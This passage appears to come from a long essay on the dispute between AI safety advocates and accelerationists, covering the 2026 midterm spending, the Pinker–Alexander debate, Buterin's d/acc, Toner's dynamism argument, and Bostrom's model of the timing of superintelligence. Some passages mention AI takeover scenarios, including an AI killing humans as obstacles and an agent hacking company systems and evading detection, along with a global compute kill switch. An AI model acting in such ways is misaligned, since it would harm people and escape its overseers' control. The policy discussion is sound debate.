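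This shows that people with money at stake were unusually active, but it doesn't show that anyone coordinated them. One would expect a sudden rise when thousands of people react to the same news. Because Johnston searched for the attacks, his sample also can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. He found critics with no known industry links, including a few on the left who think the warnings are marketing. He also admits that well-funded groups are promoting fear of AI, so "follow the money" is an equally good argument against either side.

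The administration did not keep one position on AI for long. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists that autumn's coverage of a White House split over AI policy, a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a summit at which the biggest AI companies promised Trump to police themselves.

### Do they want control?

The accusation of seeking control can mean that safety advocates want the state to have more power over AI, or that they want an advantage for themselves and their friends. The first is often true, and many advocates say so openly. A ban on superintelligence needs enforcement, and Yudkowsky's version would track every graphics processor sold. A libertarian can object to that much state power without suspecting the advocates' motives.

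The second meaning needs evidence that the rules would help the people who propose them, and some exists. If complying with a safety law cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $100 million and 0.02% for one earning $10 billion. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would restrict competition whatever its purpose, and small rivals would be right to ask who decides the pace. Some of the people involved also have family or financial ties. Texas Public Radio notes that Holden Karnofsky, who founded what is now Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The Dossier says that Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. If evaluators come from organisations that depend on the same few donors, outsiders have reason to doubt their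 independence.

But the laws that safety advocates have supported mostly exempt small companies. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and the RAISE Act has its revenue threshold. The burden falls on the leading companies, which may explain why some of their investors have spent so much to prevent such laws. The Dossier's claim that both kinds of doomer want to be in charge also misdescribes those who want a ban. Sanders's proposal would stop Anthropic from building its main product. The Dossier's charge of "unilateral disarmament" is doubtful too, since Shapira's page says Amodei's call included a caveat about China and controls on chips.

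So the charge has some force against the companies, but much less against the researchers and campaigners who want those companies stopped. It would be stronger if a safety law drove small developers out of business or if evaluators approved a donor's model without proper scrutiny. Nobody has yet shown that either has happened. Like Andreessen's bootlegger argument, the charge also applies to the people making it, since looser rules would benefit Andreessen's investments and Huang's chip sales.

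Torres and other critics who accuse the field of loving technology too much can accept part of the charge that it seeks control, since they also object to a small group deciding what AI humanity gets. This may be why the charge appeals to a wider range of people than the Luddite label does. Both people who distrust billionaires and billionaires who distrust regulators can believe it.

### What the midterms decided

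Most of the candidates each network backed won in the November 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59%), as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (at least 85%), with two races still uncalled. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it.

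The contested races are more informative, though their results are mixed. Bores lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so industry money alone can't explain his defeat. Across the campaign, Public First reported spending more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, which doesn't fit the picture of a poor safety movement facing a rich industry.

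Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, although two committees linked to the pro-industry side spent $4.8 million on her. Two House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, lost as well, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, says that several Republicans supported by Public First also lost.

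Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in Congress two years after Newsom vetoed the bill. Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law, also won a seat. Both are Democrats, and Democrats won nearly everywhere, so they may have won more because of the national swing than because of AI.

Voters did care about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and other exit polling found that 56% considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and candidates in Texas and Ohio campaigned against them and won. This is strong evidence that the industry had become unpopular, but it does little to show that voters shared the researchers' fear of extinction. Donors had also grown wary, and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's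 employees protested.

Helping a candidate win did not guarantee that candidate's support on AI policy either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI laws. Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails and says AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, which makes blocking a bill much easier than passing one.

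### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the best-known defenders of progress, dismisses AI doom but wants AI made safe. His position is hard to square with the idea that this dispute is about liking technology. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined and explained why in an open letter. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he argued that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and he wants to address them through careful engineering with independent oversight, legal responsibility and human control. He also admitted that he had underestimated both language models and the recklessness of the companies releasing them.

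In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responded to Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise without limit. Pinker thinks every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He added that Pinker had repeatedly predicted an end to this progress since 2019.

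Alexander's reply deals well with the idea that AI is about to stop improving, but less well with the need for experiments, which might slow even a very clever machine. Still, Pinker's point doesn't show that AI is safe, because a system that is far from omniscient and has to run many experiments could still be better than people at the things that would let it take control.

Pinker returned to the argument on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). In the subtitle, he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He begins with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because humans are in its way. Pinker finds this absurd, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

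The same scenario has AI curing most diseases and ending poverty before it turns on people. Its authors think the technology could do almost everything its admirers hope for, which is partly why it frightens them. Pinker expects less good and less harm from AI. He and Alexander both want research on making it safe, but Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow its development.

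## Proposals for common ground between safety advocates and the progress movement

Before Pinker, the progress writer Jason Crawford also wanted AI made safe without a slowdown. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress, 2023), he asked other admirers of technology to stop treating concern about safety as an enemy. Several others have since looked for positions both sides could accept.

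### Safety as an achievement

Crawford counts the seat belt as progress, just like the car, because safety has never come naturally. Fire, plague and famine could once kill anyone at any age. Technology removed many of these dangers and added others, such as boiler explosions and car crashes, which people then had to learn to prevent.

For a long time, people learned mostly from disasters. Many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation before anyone used shielding. This method worked, but somebody had to be hurt first. In the twentieth century people began to test drugs and inspect buildings in advance, a change Crawford considers rational. People who expect to live to 80 have much more to lose from a dangerous new machine than people who could die of cholera next week.

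Crawford also thinks the concern for safety has become an obsession, and he uses nuclear power as an example of both good and bad approaches to safety. Replying to readers on The Roots of Progress, he praised the containment structures around reactors, which he credits in part for the lack of casualties at Three Mile Island. He blamed the industry's decline on a review and approval system that gave regulators no incentive to balance costs and benefits. An official may lose his job for approving a bad reactor, but nobody punishes him for blocking a good one. Crawford wants an equivalent of containment for AI without a similar approval system. He prefers the approach American transport officials took to self-driving cars, which companies have introduced cautiously and in small steps.

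He asks optimists to admit that AI has risks and to look for them. He asks pessimists to stop treating delay as the goal, and he told one reader that a pause would be bad. He also makes a political argument to the optimists that people are already worried and will adopt a different plan if nobody offers one that lets AI development continue. The data-centre bans and exit polls of 2026 suggest he was right about that.

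Readers criticized Crawford's essay on several grounds. One said he knew nobody who opposed safety altogether, only people who objected to too much of it too soon. Crawford conceded that he should have written that many see *concern* about safety as the enemy. Another argued that nobody can identify the real risks in advance. A third suspected that "solutionism" meant central planning, which Crawford denied. Another wanted him to address present harms, such as companies taking artists' work.

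The hardest question came from someone who asked what benefits a person who believes AGI will kill everyone should weigh against that risk. Crawford answered that he had written for people who dismiss the risk, not for those who expect doom. That describes the essay fairly, but solutionism offers no advice for the case that safety researchers worry about most. Reactor designers knew what they had to contain, but in this case companies can build a superintelligence and nobody yet knows how to control it.

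### Accelerating defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to fill part of that gap with d/acc, a programme he launched in November 2023. It would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without requiring them to trust whoever is in charge. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) discusses four kinds: physical resilience, such as satellite internet that keeps working in a war; defence against disease, such as faster vaccines; computer security; and tools that help people judge what is true.

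Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring usually catches new diseases early but misses this one. Within a day, people can update their pocket air testers to detect the virus, and any modern hospital can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. Most people only wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each patient would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that to 1.5 and 60% of patients isolate completely, each patient infects 0.6 others on average, and the outbreak dies out without a lockdown.

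Buterin defends each part of the programme by describing what happens without it. If people accelerate technology but neglect defence, attackers keep the advantage until a catastrophe happens or some protector takes permanent control. If people build defences but centralise power, the centre may be the source of the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. If people try to stop progress, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He therefore asks accelerationists to be selective about what they build and safety advocates to be suspicious of central control.

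Many people on both sides liked Buterin's d/acc programme. Robin Hanson and the economist Eli Dourado were at least interested enough to join him on the *d/acc closing panel* at an Ethereum conference in November 2024 (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado 2024). Agreement was easy on measures such as air filters, which hardly anyone opposes, but harder on AI. In a 2023 essay, Buterin had recommended building AI as a tool rather than as an independent agent, and linking it ever more closely to human brains. Safety advocates replied that this would be fine if there were fifty years to do it, but that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay.

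In January 2025 he suggested two answers. One was legal liability for people who use AI and for the companies that offer or develop it. He would also consider holding the owners of equipment liable for harm an AI does after hacking it, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. Liability suits libertarians because it doesn't require officials to predict which technology will be dangerous. He thought SB 1047 had made the mistake of relying on such a prediction when it set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million. But liability does little to deter armies, which he considers the most likely builders of a catastrophic AI, and it would be impossible to collect damages if humanity went extinct.

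If liability proved too weak, he would support having the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would need new signatures each week from each of three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. This goes well beyond his position a few months earlier, when, according to Wiblin and Harris's summary, he rejected slowing or pausing AI. It also fits awkwardly with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

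Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a program that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Safety then depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, which critics doubt. His examples of problems humanity has solved included smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. One reader objected that people fixed all of these after years of damage, and that fixing problems afterwards would not help against a technology that kills everyone the first time it goes wrong. Another pointed out that there is still no good defence against nuclear weapons after eighty years. AI could also make attacks much easier. If there were ten times as many attempts to release a virus, defences would have to fail a tenth as often to keep the danger the same.

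### Dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, so many accelerationists see her as an opponent. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) says the anti-technology label is "totally out of step" with the early adopters and admirers of the industrial revolution she knows in AI safety, though this is one insider's impression and not a survey. But she also thinks critics are right to dislike something about the field, and that Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* explains what it is.

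Postrel divides people into dynamists, who like a world of constant invention and competition, and stasists, who want stability and control. Both groups include people on the left and the right. In the 1990s, some conservatives opposed free trade as a threat to national sovereignty, and some progressives opposed it as unjust. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon formed a similar pair at the Pro-Human Assembly in 2026.

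Toner lists several stasist habits in AI safety:

- assuming that it is safer to have fewer leading AI projects, and ideally only one;
- trying to keep dangerous AI in few hands instead of preparing society for its spread;
- treating government licences for the most advanced models as the obvious policy, as many people did for some months in 2023;
- asking for a "theory of victory", which tends to mean planning for a single end state.

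Toner's harshest criticism is of Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines inventors drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation. He writes that a civilisation would need to watch everyone in the world in real time to be able to cope with any black ball. Toner replies that if such inventions exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She suspects that many dangerous inventions are closer to dark grey, meaning the outcome depends on how society handles them. Treating every grey ball as black would impose the surveillance on worlds that didn't need it.

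She argues that people who love open-ended progress also have a reason to prevent an AI takeover, because a world in which AIs make all the decisions would not be dynamic in any sense she cares about, however busy its economy was. She asks the critics to take the dangers seriously and safety advocates to give up solutions that concentrate power. She thinks both could support transparency, whistleblower protections, independent auditors, defensive technology and mostly open models, with some extra caution before developers release the most advanced ones.

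Toner admits that she has no complete solution. Her contrast helps identify a policy's drawbacks, which by her standard are very large for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but it can't show whether the policy is worth adopting despite them. Among people who prefer dynamism, those who think superintelligence is a black ball will accept the ban, and those who think it is grey won't. Still, her essay is good evidence that the criticism about control has supporters inside the field, and she says the field had already begun to worry more about concentrated power.

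### A conservative case for alignment

AE Studio, the company behind the 2024 survey of alignment researchers, aimed its proposal at American Republicans. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, posted on LessWrong after Donald Trump's election victory that year, presents preventing human extinction as conservative in the most basic sense. The company asks safety advocates to stop calling for slowdowns and restrictive rules and to seek government funding for research instead. Conservatives, in turn, would have to accept that AGI is a real danger.

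The idea depends on the "alignment tax", which is researchers' term for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. If safety work would reduce a model's ability by 5%, the company has a reason to skip it. AE Studio hopes that researchers can find "negative alignment taxes", methods that make AI both safer and more capable, so that companies adopt them out of self-interest. It predicted that the new government would not tolerate a large alignment tax. On this view, even Marc Andreessen could come to fund alignment research.

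AE Studio reported promising meetings with senior congressional staff and people from the House task force on AI. It said they took the problem seriously once it explained how little anyone knows about how AI models work internally and described the danger of Chinese spying. It also said some were open to a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio gave no names or votes to support its account, and it acknowledges that it was seeking funding for the kind of research it does.

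Several readers disliked the idea of winning a race with China. One wrote a dialogue about two drivers playing chicken, in which the first is confident because he steers well, but good steering only encourages both drivers to turn later. Negative taxes in general have a similar problem. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people who care mainly about their own survival would gamble more readily than humanity should. Better safety methods might therefore not always reduce the danger, because these people might launch sooner. Some precautions, such as waiting, will also never make a product more capable.

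Politics over the next two years also worked against the proposal. JD Vance gave his Paris speech three months after the election. Many of the conservatives who did join safety advocates, like Bannon, wanted to slow AI and had little interest in making it more useful.

### Agreements between named opponents

Two people who had disagreed about SB 1047 found something narrower to support in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the free-market Mercatus Center, had opposed the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, thought better of it. They proposed that AI companies should:

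1. tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, though not how they achieved it;
2. publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow;
3. publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that their models won't cause a catastrophe;
4. protect employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks.

Ball and Kokotajlo agree that nobody knows how far AI will advance in the next decade, and that voters can't make good policy about systems they have never heard of. Ball conceded that these measures could become law, and Kokotajlo conceded that regulators would not have to approve the safety cases. They wrote that nearly everyone in AI is enthusiastic about technological change, and that they were "probably long-run allies". The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, republished the article.

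Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that includes Yoshua Bengio, and New York's RAISE Act includes some of what Ball and Kokotajlo wanted. But a company could publish an alarming safety case and continue as before, so transparency helps only if somebody is able and willing to act on what they learn. The two men still disagreed about who should have the power to act.

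A year later, Kokotajlo took part in a broader agreement. He and two other *AI 2027* forecasters had predicted that AI might transform the world within a decade, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that it would spread gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.

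| Point agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Whether current progress is leading there soon |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it in a laboratory or only through slow contact with the real world |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores show about real jobs |
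| AI may still fail at booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then | Whether such flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls will work on superhuman AI |
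| Today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether people could safely hand over such control later |
| Companies should be open about safety and accept independent audits | Nothing stated |
| Governments need experts who can follow the industry | Nothing stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated research would cause an explosion in ability or run into bottlenecks |

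The three points with no unresolved questions all concern policy or the value of using AI, so people with very different forecasts can support the same modest laws. Three prominent forecasters of catastrophe also agreed that AI products should spread. But the two sides' long-term forecasts were far apart. The *AI 2027* group's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

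Neither team claims to have closed that gap. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground is hard to find. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" because the project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and soon overcome any limits people can now identify. The agreement also has little to do with accelerationists, since Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will be as powerful as either Andreessen or Kokotajlo expects.

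Ball and Kokotajlo had asked companies to reveal only that a capability existed. In 2026, *AI 2040 transparency plan* went further by considering who should see companies' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centres, so "transparency" now covers very different demands. The plan is part of a proposal called Plan A, which includes an agreement between the United States and China that each could verify without trusting the other. Caleb Watney's move from the Institute for Progress to Coefficient Giving is a more practical link between the two movements.

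### Whether people can fix mistakes afterwards

Crawford's history of safety and Buterin's list of solved problems both depend on people surviving disasters and learning from them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need for real-world feedback to limit the pace of AI progress, which would leave time for corrections. Yudkowsky thinks nobody will get a second attempt after the first serious mistake with a superintelligence. If he is right, success with cars and reactors is weak evidence about AI.

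Small failures can't easily settle this. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and gets caught, that is evidence both that people can notice and correct mistakes and that AI systems do dangerous things their developers didn't intend. A more capable agent might not get caught. Kokotajlo's group and Kapoor and Narayanan have been working together on measurements that could show early which of their predicted futures is coming.

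### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" gave safety advocates their best-known argument for patience, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) offers a case for moving quickly. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. Because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Marginal Revolution, the blog Tyler Cowen co-writes, posted the paper's abstract in February 2026.

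His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, only about 0.07% would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

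(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medicine. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, 1,400 would become 60 and the threshold would fall to 33%.

In that less hopeful case, the young and the old should also disagree about how much risk to accept. A 20-year-old who expects 60 more years would accept a risk of up to 25% to gain another 20, because 1 − 60 ÷ 80 = 0.25. An 80-year-old who expects eight more years would accept up to 71% for the same gain.

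Few people want to wait forever, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky seems to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his model, if the risk starts low, the best choice is to launch almost immediately. If it starts higher, the best delay is usually a few years, and less than ten unless the risk is very high and research is slow. Both very fast and very slow research favour an early launch, because fast research soon lowers the risk enough and slow research lowers it too little to justify waiting. Caring less about the distant future generally makes longer delays worthwhile. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

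A simpler calculation shows what drives these results. It assumes that eight billion people are alive and that a successful superintelligence would end death on the day it launches, an assumption that favors the case for speed. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. The table shows the expected number of survivors among people alive today.

| Risk of extinction now | Risk after a year's delay | Expected survivors if launched now | Expected survivors after the delay | Effect of the delay |
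|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 6,400 million | 6,509 million | 109 million more |
| 20% | 19.8% | 6,400 million | 6,366 million | 34 million fewer |
| 20% | 21% | 6,400 million | 6,271 million | 129 million fewer |
| 1% | 0.9% | 7,920 million | 7,867 million | 53 million fewer |

The first three rows assume the same starting risk and the same miraculous medicine. They differ only in how the risk changes during the year, which determines whether the delay saves or loses more than 100 million lives. In the third row the risk rises, perhaps because a less careful company takes the lead. With a starting risk of 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about 3% of that risk, bringing it down to 19.4%. With a starting risk of 1%, the delay would have to remove more than three-quarters of the risk. If the risk starts below about 0.8%, a one-year delay isn't worthwhile even if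 it removes all of the risk.

Delay looks better if we assume AI will do less for medicine. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the second row would change from a loss of 34 million lives to a gain of about 11 million. Counting future generations, as "Astronomical Waste" does, favors delay far more, because almost any reduction in the risk would then justify waiting a year.

In the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has left out other important factors and that he might never write the planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk. He doesn't claim that only existing people matter, and explains elsewhere in that discussion that their interests may be one component of a more plausible view. A critic there expected people to ignore such caveats and quote the paper as a general endorsement of speed. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician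 Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain from a cure for ageing than most people alive, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Who has to prove their case

Nobody can measure how much of the risk a year of safety research would remove, so whichever side has to produce the evidence will lose the argument. Developers will carry on if safety advocates must show that a year of research would remove at least 3% of the risk, but they will wait if they must first show that waiting would achieve nothing.

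Postrel considers it typical of stasists to make people justify new ideas to boards and commissions, and Crawford blames that requirement for the decline of nuclear power. The people who signed the 2023 pause letter wanted developers of powerful AI to justify themselves in advance. Ball and Kokotajlo's safety cases fall in between, since a company would have to publish its reasons but not convince a regulator. That would satisfy many dynamists, but not anyone who thinks the first mistake could kill everyone, because a company could still go ahead even if nobody believed its reasons.
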